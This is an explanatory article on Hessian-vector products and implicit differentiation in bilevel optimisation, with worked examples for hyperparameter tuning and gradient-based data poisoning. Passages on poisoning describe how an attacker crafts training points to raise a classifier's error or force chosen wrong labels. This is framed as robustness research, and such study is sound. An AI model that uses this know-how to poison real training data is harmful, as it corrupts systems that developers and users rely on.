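# Hessian-vector products in gradient-based hyperparameter optimisation and data poisoning

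## Hyperparameters, poisoned data and the Hessian

A Hessian-vector product is the result of multiplying a model's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss, by a vector. Software can compute it without building the matrix, in a small multiple of the time needed for an ordinary gradient. This makes it practical to work out how a trained model's performance would differ if its developers had used slightly different training settings, initial parameters or training data. Hyperparameter optimisation uses this information to choose settings that improve a model. Research on data poisoning uses it to find the training data that would harm a model most, usually to measure how robust a learning method is.

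### Training, tuning and poisoning

A model such as a neural network turns an input (an image, say) into an output (a label). The output depends on the model's parameters, d numbers that together form a vector w. The training loss, L, measures how badly the model does on the training examples, and training adjusts w to make L small, usually by gradient descent. The gradient of L is a vector of slopes, one for each parameter, that points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a short step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient at the new position, and repeats this hundreds or millions of times.

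Before training a neural network by gradient descent, developers must choose the step size, the number of layers and many other settings, called hyperparameters. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, introduces them as the "bells and whistles" of neural-network learning. A common hyperparameter is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that developers add to L to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in its training set. The model overfits if the penalty is too weak and largely ignores the data if it is too strong.

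To set one such hyperparameter, developers hold back some data as a validation set, train the model with several candidate values, and keep the value that does best on that set. In *Efficient multiple hyperparameter learning for log-linear models* (2007), Do, Foo and Ng consider this method simple and reliable for a single hyperparameter but infeasible for many. They wanted separate penalties for fifteen groups of features in a program that predicts how RNA molecules fold. With ten candidate values for each group, trying every combination would require 10¹⁵ trainings. They estimated that their own search, which followed a gradient, took about as much computation as twenty trainings.

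Data poisoning changes the training examples instead of the hyperparameters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as deliberately injecting crafted malicious samples into a training set to manipulate the model, and lists web scraping, open datasets and outside data vendors among the possible routes. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) notes that an attacker usually cannot edit an existing training database but may be able to add to it. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts, so false feedback could gradually degrade the detector.

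A poisoning point is a training example whose content the attacker chooses. The attacker may use such points to raise the model's overall error (an indiscriminate attack) or to change its output on chosen inputs (a targeted attack).

### The bilevel problem

Mathematically, tuning a hyperparameter and choosing a poisoning point are the same problem. Let z stand for the outer variables, meaning whatever stays fixed during training and is now open to optimisation. Let V be the outer objective, normally the loss of the trained model on data kept apart from the training set. The problem is then:

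minimise or maximise V(w\*(z), z) over z,

where w\*(z) is the w that minimises L(w, z).

This is a bilevel problem because evaluating V for each candidate z requires a separate training run, which is itself an optimisation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) traces the idea to economics, where a leader moves first and a follower responds with its best move. Here the leader picks z, and the follower's response is the training run.

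| Task | Outer variables z | Outer objective V | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | regularisation strengths, learning rates | loss on validation data | minimise |
| Meta-learning | the parameters from which training starts | loss on new tasks after training | minimise |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | contents of the poisoning points | loss on clean validation data | maximise |
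| Poisoning towards chosen wrong labels | contents of the poisoning points | loss measured against the attacker's labels | minimise |

The last row shows that the sign depends partly on how one writes V. To make a digit classifier read eights as threes, Muñoz-González and colleagues relabel the eights in the validation set as threes and minimise the loss on those labels. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), the attacker also minimises V, which adds the attacker's risk (for instance, the distance between the trained parameters and the ones the attacker wants) to a penalty for altering the data. In the plain indiscriminate case, though, the tuner and the attacker have opposite goals for the same validation loss. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) therefore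 puts both into one formula, in which the defender chooses hyperparameters to minimise the loss and the attacker chooses points to maximise it.

The outer variables can be almost anything continuous. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call z "metaparameters" and include the choice of training data. That choice is discrete, with 2ⁿ possible training sets for n candidate examples, so they replace it with a continuous weight on each example and take the gradient with respect to the weights. *Your Hypergradient is Skewed* (2026) starts from the same formulation for tuning, meta-learning and data reweighting, and *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) adds synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning.

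Bilevel problems are hard in general. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that theirs is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, and that V can have many local maxima and minima as a function of z even when training itself has a single minimum. Following a gradient therefore leads to a local optimum, which may not be the best one. This is tolerable for tuning. In robustness testing, however, it means that the damage a gradient-based attack achieves is a lower bound on what the same attacker could do with a perfect search, so a weak attack may be due to either a robust learner or a poor search.

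Researchers working on tuning and on poisoning reached this problem separately. Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, showed how to compute the gradient for several hyperparameters at once, using second derivatives of the training loss and the implicit function theorem, which gives derivatives of quantities that an equation defines only indirectly. Do and colleagues adapted the approach in 2007 to models with very many parameters. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, by repeatedly moving one poisoning point in the direction that increased the validation loss. In their example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, that single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, though the training set held only 100 images and results varied a good deal between runs. In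 2015, Mei and Zhu gave training-set attacks a general bilevel form and solved it with the theorem Bengio had used, for learners whose training loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, computed gradients backwards through an entire training run and used them to tune thousands of hyperparameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues borrowed this tuning technique in 2017 to poison neural networks.

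### The hypergradient and its two matrices

What all these methods compute is the hypergradient, the gradient of V with respect to z, taken through training. (Engstrom and colleagues call it the metagradient.) It has one entry for each outer variable, and that entry is the rate at which V would change if one altered the variable slightly and trained again. A tuner steps against the hypergradient and an indiscriminate attacker steps along it. By the chain rule,

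dV/dz = ∂V/∂z + (dw\*/dz)ᵀ ∇V,

where ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the parameters and the raised T marks a transposed matrix. The first term counts only if z appears in V directly. In tuning and poisoning it usually does not, because V is a loss on separate data and z affects it only by changing the trained model. In the second term, ∇V is an ordinary gradient and cheap to compute. The difficulty lies in dw\*/dz, which records how each trained parameter responds to each outer variable. A neural network has no formula for w\*(z) that one could simply differentiate, so the response has to come from the second derivatives of L, which form two matrices.

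The Hessian, H, is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to w. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope of L along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Near a minimum, H is like stiffness, in that a given push shifts the trained parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.

The mixed second-derivative matrix contains the derivatives of L taken once with respect to z and once with respect to w. It describes how much the slope of L along each parameter changes when an outer variable changes.

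A model with a single weight is enough to show both. Take

L = ½(w − a)² + ½λw² and V = ½(w − b)²,

with a = 3, λ = 0.5 and b = 1. Here a is a training datum, and the first term of L pulls the weight towards it. The hyperparameter λ is a regularisation strength, and its term pulls the weight towards zero. The number b is a validation datum. The slope of L is (w − a) + λw, which reaches zero at w\* = a/(1 + λ) = 3/1.5. The trained weight is therefore 2, and V is 0.5.

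Someone tuning this model varies λ. Raising λ to 2 lowers the trained weight to 1, which matches b, and V falls to 0. An attacker varies a instead. Raising a to 4.5 increases the trained weight to 3, and V rises to 2. The Hessian at the starting values is 1 + λ = 1.5 in both cases, but the mixed derivative differs. For λ it equals w, which is 2, so a higher λ adds to the slope and lowers the weight. For a it is −1, so a higher a raises the weight. In a network with many parameters, switching from tuning to poisoning likewise changes the mixed matrix but not the Hessian.

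### Why the matrices do not fit in memory

The Hessian of a model with d parameters has d² entries. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked two networks that are very small by current standards. One has 25,393 parameters and tells apart two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Its Hessian would have about 645 million entries and take up 2.6 GB in 32-bit numbers. The other has 198,785 parameters, roughly eight times as many, and separates aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its Hessian would have about 39.5 billion entries and take up 158 GB, about sixty times as much memory.

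Their computer had 64 GB of main memory and two graphics cards with 11 GB each. The smaller Hessian would have fitted on one card. The larger one would not have fitted anywhere in the machine, even if they had used its symmetry to store only half the entries.

The size of the mixed matrix is a bigger problem in poisoning, because every pixel of every poisoning point is an outer variable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimised 350 points at a time, or 274,400 pixel values for MNIST and 1,075,200 for CIFAR-10. With one row per pixel and one column per parameter, the mixed matrix would need about 28 GB for MNIST and 855 GB for CIFAR-10. Tuning a single regularisation strength gives a mixed matrix with only one row.

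Time is also an obstacle. Do and colleagues estimate that, for the kind of model they studied, computing a full Hessian takes about d times as long as computing one gradient. Standard methods for inverting it take time proportional to d³, so inversion would take about 480 times as long for the larger of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' two networks as for the smaller. Engstrom and colleagues work with models that have billions of parameters. With one billion parameters, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up four million terabytes.

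However, the hypergradient can be computed from products of each matrix with a vector, without forming either matrix in full. For the CIFAR-10 network, H times a vector is a list of 198,785 numbers, or about 0.8 MB. In 1994, Barak Pearlmutter published a way to compute this product exactly, with about as much computation as a gradient takes, and in 2007 Do and colleagues built their tuning method on Hessian-vector products.

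## Computing a Hessian-vector product

Entry j of Hv is the sum, over all parameters i, of the second derivative ∂²L/∂wⱼ∂wᵢ times vᵢ. Since v is a fixed list of numbers, one can do the weighting first and differentiate afterwards:

Hv = ∇(v·∇L).

The expression in brackets is the dot product of v with the training gradient ∇L. It is a single number that depends on w, so any software that can differentiate a loss can also differentiate this expression, without constructing H.

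Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, derived the product differently. Suppose the parameters move a short distance r along v. The gradient at the new position is

∇L(w + rv) = ∇L(w) + rHv + terms in r² and higher.

Hv is therefore the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, measured at r = 0. Pearlmutter credits Werbos with finding the same algorithm in 1988 using the scalar v·∇L. Møller derived it in another way in *Exact Calculation of the Product of the Hessian Matrix*.

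For example, the methods give the same Hessian-vector product for the loss L = w₁²w₂ + w₂³ at w = (1, 2) with v = (1, −1). The gradient is (2w₁w₂, w₁² + 3w₂²), which equals (4, 13) at this point.

- **From the full matrix.** The diagonal entries of H are 2w₂ = 4 and 6w₂ = 12, and both off-diagonal entries are 2w₁ = 2. Multiplying by v gives (4 − 2, 2 − 12) = (2, −10).
- **From the scalar.** Here v·∇L = 2w₁w₂ − w₁² − 3w₂². Its derivatives are 2w₂ − 2w₁ = 2 and 2w₁ − 6w₂ = −10.
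- **From the change along v.** At (1 + r, 2 − r) the gradient is (4 + 2r − 2r², 13 − 10r + 4r²). The coefficients of r are 2 and −10.

The same two identities work for the mixed second-derivative matrix M, which has one row per outer variable and one column per parameter. For a vector q with one entry per parameter, Mq is the gradient of q·∇L with respect to z instead of w. In the one-weight model of the previous section, ∇L is (w − a) + λw, so q·∇L is q(w − a + λw). Its derivative is qw with respect to λ and −q with respect to a. With w = 2 and q = 1, these are 2 and −1, the mixed derivatives found earlier. For a vector u with one entry per outer variable, Mᵀu is the rate at which ∇L changes as z moves along u.

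Hyperparameter tuning and data poisoning share a Hessian. When they also share an outer objective, both can use the same vector q, as in the formulas in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020).

### Forward and reverse mode

Software computes these derivatives by automatic differentiation. A program that computes L is a sequence of elementary operations whose derivatives are known, and automatic differentiation combines those derivatives by the chain rule. The result is exact apart from rounding. For the two-weight loss, the program might compute a = w₁² = 1, b = aw₂ = 2 and c = w₂³ = 8, and then L = b + c = 10.

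Forward mode computes each intermediate value together with its rate of change in a chosen direction v. For v = (1, −1), a changes at the rate 2w₁ × 1 = 2. The rate for b is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, the rate for c is 3w₂² × (−1) = −12, and the rate for L is 3 − 12 = −9, which equals v·∇L = 4 − 13. Each sweep gives the slope in only one direction, so a full gradient needs one sweep per parameter.

Reverse mode runs the program once, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from L. The derivative of L with respect to a is w₂ = 2, so the derivative with respect to w₁ is 2 × 2w₁ = 4. The derivative with respect to w₂ is a + 3w₂² = 13. One backward sweep yields the whole gradient, however many parameters there are, and for this reason *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) calls reverse mode the field's mainstay. (Neural-network researchers know it as backpropagation.)

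*The Autodiff Cookbook*, part of the documentation for the Python automatic differentiation library JAX, estimates that a forward-mode or reverse-mode sweep takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function alone. Forward mode uses less memory because it can discard each value once later operations no longer need it. Reverse mode must keep the values for the backward sweep, so its memory use grows with the depth of the network.

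Pearlmutter's method applies forward mode to the program that computes the gradient. In the example, the backward sweep computes p = w₂, g₁ = 2w₁p and g₂ = a + 3w₂². Along v, p changes at the rate −1. The rate for g₁ is 2 × (1 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) = 2, and the rate for g₂ is 2 + 6w₂ × (−1) = −10. The rates for g₁ and g₂ are the entries of Hv.

The conversion is just as mechanical for a network. Each line of the gradient program gets a second line that computes the rate of change of its result, reusing values the gradient program has already computed. Pearlmutter worked out the conversion for ordinary backpropagation and for several other kinds of network, including Boltzmann machines, whose units switch on and off at random. Time and memory grow in proportion to d instead of d². As with a gradient, the time also grows with the number of training examples in the sum.

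### Three orders of differentiation

There are three practical ways to combine the modes. A fourth, using forward mode twice, is impractical because it would need a separate sweep for every parameter. The name of each combination gives the outer operation first.

| Order | Procedure | Values held in memory | Also yields ∇L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-over-reverse | compute ∇L by reverse mode, take its dot product with v, apply reverse mode again | those of the forward and the backward sweep | yes |
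| Forward-over-reverse | apply forward mode to the program for ∇L | those of the forward sweep, with their rates of change | yes |
| Reverse-over-forward | compute v·∇L by forward mode, then apply reverse mode | those of the forward sweep, with their rates of change | no |

In theory, all three methods take roughly four times as long as evaluating the loss, or twice as long as computing a gradient. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues tested this on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024). They used three standard networks: ResNet34 and ViT, which classify images, and BERT, which processes text.

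In compiled JAX code, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient on all three networks. Reverse-over-reverse was slightly slower than the other two orders, which took nearly the same time. PyTorch gave similar ratios for ResNet34, but for ViT and BERT a product took four to five times as long as a gradient, and forward-over-reverse was slower than reverse-over-reverse. Dagréou and colleagues suspect this was because PyTorch's interface for these operations was immature. They could not compile the PyTorch code because the compiler did not support forward mode.

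Memory use also depended on the software. A Hessian-vector product generally needed two to three times as much memory as a gradient. Without compilation, JAX used the most memory for reverse-over-reverse, as theory predicts. With compilation, the difference between the orders disappeared. In PyTorch, forward-over-reverse used more memory than reverse-over-forward and almost as much as reverse-over-reverse.

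The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends forward-over-reverse as the most efficient order in principle, and more recent measurements support this for bilevel problems. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that every open-source library they checked for such problems used reverse-over-reverse. Applying reverse mode to a whole training run produces products of the form vᵀH, which the libraries compute with a second reverse sweep. Since H is symmetric, vᵀH has the same entries as Hv, so they could use forward-over-reverse instead.

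Kemaev and colleagues made this change for language models with 57 to 306 million parameters. Each update of the outer variables took a median of 12% less time, and up to 25% less on GPUs. The memory savings were much larger (see the section on deep networks). Some of the gain came from storing training gradients that the standard version had to recompute, rather than from the order of differentiation. They advise trying all three orders on each problem, which seems right given how much the results vary between libraries.

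### Finite differences

One can also approximate Hv with nothing but ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇L(w + rv) − ∇L(w)) / r.

This takes one extra gradient if ∇L(w) is already known, and almost no programming. The difficulty is choosing r. In the two-weight example, the formula gives (2 − 2r, −10 + 4r), so r = 0.1 yields (1.8, −9.6) instead of the exact (2, −10). The difference is truncation error, which comes from the ignored terms in r² and shrinks in proportion to r.

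Making r tiny does not help, because computers store a limited number of digits. With r = 10⁻⁸, 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + r to 1 and 2 − r to 2. The two gradients are then identical, and the estimate is (0, 0). Pearlmutter points out that the calculation loses precision twice, when adding the tiny rv to w and when subtracting two nearly equal gradients. Dividing by r then magnifies the rounding error in proportion to 1/r.

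The best r balances the two errors. For numbers of ordinary size, it is near the square root of the relative rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic it is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and only three or four digits of the answer are reliable. In 64-bit arithmetic it is about 10⁻⁸, and about eight digits are reliable. The displacement is rv, so r should be smaller when v is long.

A central difference, (∇L(w + rv) − ∇L(w − rv)) / (2r), requires two gradient evaluations but has a truncation error proportional to r². In the two-weight example, this error is zero for any r because the r² terms in the two gradients cancel and there are no higher-order terms.

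### Checking a single product

A wrong Hessian-vector product still looks plausible, so it is worth running three quick checks on the code before building on it.

**Symmetry.** For any two vectors u and v, u·Hv must equal v·Hu. In the example, u = (3, 1) gives u·Hv = 6 − 10 = −4. Multiplying H by u gives (14, 18), so v·Hu = 14 − 18 = −4. A mismatch beyond rounding often means that the two calls used different data or different random numbers, as happens with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Passing this check doesn't show that the code is correct, because code that returned 2Hv, or v itself, would also pass.

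The product should agree with a central difference of gradients computed on the same data with the same random numbers. Trying several values of the step size r helps. If the code is correct, the discrepancy should fall as r shrinks, then rise once rounding error dominates. If it levels off at a substantial value instead, the product is probably wrong.

The tolerance when comparing derivatives numerically has to allow for rounding. JAX's documentation compares automatic derivatives of a small model's loss with central differences of the loss, using a step of 10⁻⁴. One pair of values, 1.3007 and 1.3041, differs by about 0.0035. The loss is about 2.97, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Dividing this gap by the step gives 0.0024, so rounding can account for most or all of the difference. JAX's check_grads function runs such comparisons for second derivatives.

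On a model with a few dozen parameters, one can check the product code by computing the full Hessian H, multiplying it by v directly, and comparing the results. The JAX documentation does this for a function of 1,200 variables, and the two answers agree to within its tolerance of about one part in ten thousand. One can also recover H from the product code, because multiplying by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one column of H. In the example, (1, 0) should give (4, 2) and (0, 1) should give (2, 12).

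Passing these checks shows that the product is correct, but a hypergradient built from it may still be inaccurate, as a later section discusses.

### Networks with piecewise-linear activations

Each unit of a network passes its total input through an activation function. The second derivative of this function appears in Pearlmutter's companion lines for the backward sweep. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Its slope is therefore 0 or 1, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at an input of zero, where it does not exist.

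H is still nonzero because the loss is usually a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs depend on products of weights from different layers. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, explains that automatic differentiation returns the second derivatives with the activation pattern held fixed, that is, with each unit kept on or off as it was. It therefore leaves out the curvature that arises when a parameter change switches units on or off.

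A loss with one weight shows how large the omission can be. Let L be the average of max(0, w − xᵢ) over 1,000 data points xᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope of L is the fraction of points below w, so it rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as w does, which is a curvature of 1 over that interval. Automatic differentiation returns 0 because each of the 1,000 terms is piecewise linear. Adding the term −zw to the loss, where z is an outer variable, moves the minimum to w = z. The trained weight then changes as much as z does, but the computed Hessian is still zero and cannot be used to predict this change.

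In real networks, the omission is only partial. For a smooth loss, a prediction based on slope and curvature has an error that shrinks with the cube of the step length. Itin shows that units switching on or off can add an average error that shrinks only with the square of the step length, as the curvature term does. In his experiments on CIFAR-10, this effect accounted for most of the remaining error in ReLU networks.

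ReLU also complicates the finite-difference check. If the step switches some units on or off, the result can differ from that of automatic differentiation even when the code is correct. Repeating the check with a smooth activation such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, helps to distinguish a programming error from the effect of ReLU's kink at zero.

### The Gauss-Newton product

Even an exact H may have negative eigenvalues, which means that the loss curves downwards in some directions. Many methods for computing inverse-Hessian-vector products can then fail, so researchers often replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G.

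Write the training loss as ℓ(f(w)), where f gives the model's outputs and ℓ scores them. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let S be the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The chain rule then splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ.

G is the first part, JᵀSJ. If ℓ is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, then v·Gv = (Jv)·S(Jv) is non-negative for any v, so G is positive semi-definite. A regularisation term ½λ‖w‖² adds λv to the product and makes every eigenvalue at least λ.

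Computing Gv does not require forming G either. Forward mode gives Jv, which has only as many entries as the model has outputs. Multiplying by S takes little computation, and reverse mode then applies Jᵀ. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Schraudolph (2002) developed products of this kind in *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products for Second-Order Gradient Descent*, with computation proportional to the number of parameters.

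G omits the sum on the right, which vanishes when the outputs are linear in the parameters or when ℓ is flat at the current outputs, as squared error is when the model fits its data perfectly. Otherwise, H and G can differ greatly. For example, a model with output w₁w₂ and target 4 has the loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 4)². At w = (1, 1) the output is 1, so the residual is −3. Both matrices have 1s on the diagonal, but the off-diagonal entries are −2 in H and 1 in G. For v = (1, 1), Hv is (−1, −1) and Gv is (2, 2), so they point in opposite directions. At w = (2, 2) the model fits the target exactly, so H and G are identical.

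*Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks with squared error and a fixed activation pattern, H and G differ only in the entries that link the two layers. The size of this difference is at most the average product of the residual's size and the input's size. In its experiment, the largest eigenvalues of H and G stayed close to each other for most of training.

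That is encouraging for substituting G, but it is limited evidence for hypergradients. An inverse-Hessian-vector product depends most on the smallest eigenvalues, and two matrices can agree on the largest while differing greatly on the smallest. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) also argues against ignoring the omitted part, since it is the only part of H that contains the second derivatives of the model's outputs. G is safer to invert than H, but away from a good fit the result may be a poor approximation of the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

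## Differentiating at the end of training

Ideally, training ends at parameters where the gradient of the training loss L is zero. Implicit differentiation derives the hypergradient from this condition, without using the training steps that led there. Each hypergradient requires one inverse-Hessian-vector product, and the main practical choice is how to compute it.

### The implicit formula

For every value of the outer variables z, the trained parameters w\*(z) satisfy

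∇L(w\*(z), z) = 0.

If z changes slightly and the model trains again, the gradient is zero at the new parameters too. The two effects on the gradient must therefore cancel:

Mᵀ + H (dw\*/dz) = 0.

Here Mᵀ, the transpose of the mixed second-derivative matrix, is the change that z causes in the training gradient directly. The other term is the change due to the movement of the trained parameters. Solving for that movement gives dw\*/dz = −H⁻¹Mᵀ, and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

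dV/dz = ∂V/∂z − M H⁻¹ ∇V.

The order of multiplication makes a large difference to the cost. Computing MH⁻¹ first means solving a separate linear system for every outer variable. In the CIFAR-10 attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, that would be 1,075,200 systems, one for each pixel value. Starting from the right takes a single system, however many outer variables there are:

1. Solve Hq = ∇V for the vector q.
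2. Compute dV/dz = ∂V/∂z − Mq.

Iterative solvers use H only through Hessian-vector products, so the software neither forms nor inverts it.

Entry j of q measures how sensitive V is to the slope of L along parameter j. If a change adds a small amount e to that slope, retraining changes V by −e times entry j of q.

In the one-weight model from the first section (a = 3, λ = 0.5, b = 1), the trained weight is 2, H is 1.5 and ∇V is w − b = 1, so q = 1/1.5 = 0.667. The mixed derivative is 2 for the regularisation strength λ and −1 for the training datum a. Multiplying these by −q gives a hypergradient of −1.333 for λ and 0.667 for a. Retraining with λ raised from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers V from 0.5 to 0.4868, a slope of about −1.32, which is close to the computed value for λ.

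### Solving for q

Solvers differ mostly in how they handle directions in which L is nearly flat. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, so its condition number is 100. Let ∇V be (1, 1), and let M be (1, −0.5) for the only outer variable.

| Method | q | Hypergradient, −Mq |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | (0.1, 10) | 4.9 |
| Conjugate gradient, 1 iteration | (0.198, 0.198) | −0.099 |
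| Conjugate gradient, 2 iterations | (0.1, 10) | 4.9 |
| Neumann series, 3 terms, step 0.1 | (0.1, 0.297) | 0.049 |
| Neumann series, 100 terms, step 0.1 | (0.1, 6.34) | 3.07 |
| H replaced by the identity | (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| Exact solution with damping of 1 | (0.091, 0.909) | 0.364 |

The flat direction dominates the exact answer, and the methods that use less computation leave out most of its contribution. Two of them give the wrong sign, so a tuner using them would adjust the hyperparameter in the wrong direction.

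**Conjugate gradient.** When all eigenvalues of H are positive, solving Hq = ∇V is equivalent to minimising ½q·Hq − q·∇V. Conjugate gradient does this with one Hessian-vector product per iteration, choosing each search direction so that a new step does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it finishes in at most d iterations, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. The number needed grows with the square root of the condition number. For a condition number of 1,000, the standard bound guarantees an error below 1%, measured in the norm defined by H, after about 84 iterations.

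This makes conjugate gradient a good choice for convex, well-regularised models, especially when every product can use the same data. It is less reliable when H has negative eigenvalues or when each product uses a different random batch, which in effect changes the matrix.

In *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*, Pedregosa (2016) examined how accurate the solution needs to be. His algorithm, HOAG, trains the model to within a tolerance, solves for q to the same tolerance by conjugate gradient, updates the hyperparameters and tightens the tolerance. He proved that the error in the hypergradient is at most proportional to the tolerance. If the tolerances have a finite sum, the search converges to a point where no small permitted change in the hyperparameters improves V to first order. The proof assumes smooth losses and an invertible Hessian at the trained parameters.

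In experiments on two text datasets and one of voice recordings, loose early tolerances made the search faster overall than computing every hypergradient to full accuracy. HOAG also tuned 1,440 regularisation strengths for a digit classifier, a task on which gradient-free methods performed poorly. However, the loss on a third set of data rose as the loss HOAG was minimising fell, so the hyperparameters themselves had overfitted.

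Successive values of q tend to be similar because each outer update is small. In *Bilevel Optimization*, Ji, Yang and Liang (2021) therefore start both training and conjugate gradient from the results of the previous outer step. This, together with a better choice of other settings, reduced the computation their theory requires.

**The Neumann series.** The inverse of H can also be written as an infinite sum:

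H⁻¹ = α [I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …].

The sum converges if every eigenvalue of H is positive and the step α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. To compute it, one starts with p = ∇V, repeatedly replaces p with p − αHp, adds up all the values of p, and multiplies the total by α. Each term after the first takes one Hessian-vector product.

In the one-weight model with α = 0.5, the factor 1 − αH is 0.25. Summing one, two or three terms gives q = 0.5, 0.625 or 0.65625, so the hypergradient for λ is −1.0, −1.25 or −1.3125, approaching −1.333 as more terms are added. With α = 2, the factor would be −2 and the sum would diverge.

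Convergence is much slower in flat directions. Along a direction with eigenvalue h, K terms recover a fraction 1 − (1 − αh)ᴷ of the exact answer. If the condition number is 1,000 and α is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, ten terms recover only 1% of the answer in the flattest direction. Reducing the error there to 1% takes about 4,600 terms.

The series is simple and tolerant of noise. Each term can use a new batch of data, and a short series cannot produce the very large values of q that a nearly singular H would otherwise cause. Ji and colleagues use larger batches for the earliest products, since an error there carries over into every later term.

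In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) extended this approach to large networks. They motivated truncating the series by relating it to unrolled differentiation, which the next section explains. They evaluated every term at the same final parameters, so memory use did not grow with the number of terms. They alternated a few training steps with each hyperparameter update instead of training to the end every time.

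In their tests on a small linear model with a known exact answer, the Neumann series often gave a more accurate direction for the hypergradient than conjugate gradient, but a less accurate vector overall. They also trained a small network, whose 6,659 weights served as hyperparameters, to alter the CIFAR-10 training images of a ResNet18 classifier. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the identity in place of H, and 94.6% with three Neumann terms. Conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than the identity. Most of the gain was therefore available without the curvature in H, which added half a point.

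Lorraine and colleagues also tuned seven hyperparameters of a language model, which reduced its test perplexity (lower is better) from 71.91 to 66.40. Bayesian optimisation reached 69.29 and took more than five times as long. Tuning 1.7 million hyperparameters lowered the perplexity only slightly further, to 66.14.

Their published formula omits the factor α in front of the series, so the implicit term is too large by a factor of 1/α. The outer step size can compensate for this when ∂V/∂z is zero. Otherwise, the two terms of the hypergradient are on different scales.

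**The identity.** Replacing H with the identity matrix takes the least compute, because it sets q = ∇V and needs no Hessian-vector products. Apart from scale, this is the first term of the Neumann series. In the one-weight model it gives −2 for λ and 1 for a, which are too large in magnitude but have the right signs. With more parameters the sign can be wrong, as the table shows. The identity makes sense when a model is so large that even a few products per update take too much compute, as long as developers check that V improves.

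### Damping

If H has an eigenvalue of zero, Hq = ∇V has either no solution or infinitely many. If an eigenvalue is merely close to zero, small errors in ∇V produce large errors in q. The usual remedy is damping, which means solving

(H + δI)q = ∇V

for a small positive number δ. Like a regularisation penalty, this adds δ to every eigenvalue. If δ is larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue, the system has a unique solution and conjugate gradient works again.

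Damping also speeds up the solvers. In the two-parameter example, δ = 1 reduces the condition number from 100 to 11/1.1 = 10. But damping introduces bias, which is greatest in flat directions. In the same example, the second entry of q falls from 10 to 0.909, while the first hardly changes. In the one-weight model, δ = 0.5 changes the hypergradient for λ from −1.333 to −1.0.

The damped answer is exact for a training problem whose loss has an added penalty of ½δ times the squared distance from the current trained parameters. Using a large δ therefore amounts to assuming that retraining would barely move the model. Several values are worth trying, since the smallest δ that keeps the solver stable introduces the least bias.

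### Kronecker-factored curvature

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) replaces H with a matrix that is easy to invert directly. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to train networks faster. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix G and ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block for each layer.

For a fully connected layer, each training example contributes a Kronecker product of two small matrices to the block. One comes from the layer's inputs, and the other describes how the loss curves as the layer's outputs change. (The Kronecker product B ⊗ A consists of copies of A, each multiplied by one entry of B.) The exact block is the average of these products. KFAC instead averages the input matrices to get A and the output matrices to get B, then approximates the block by B ⊗ A.

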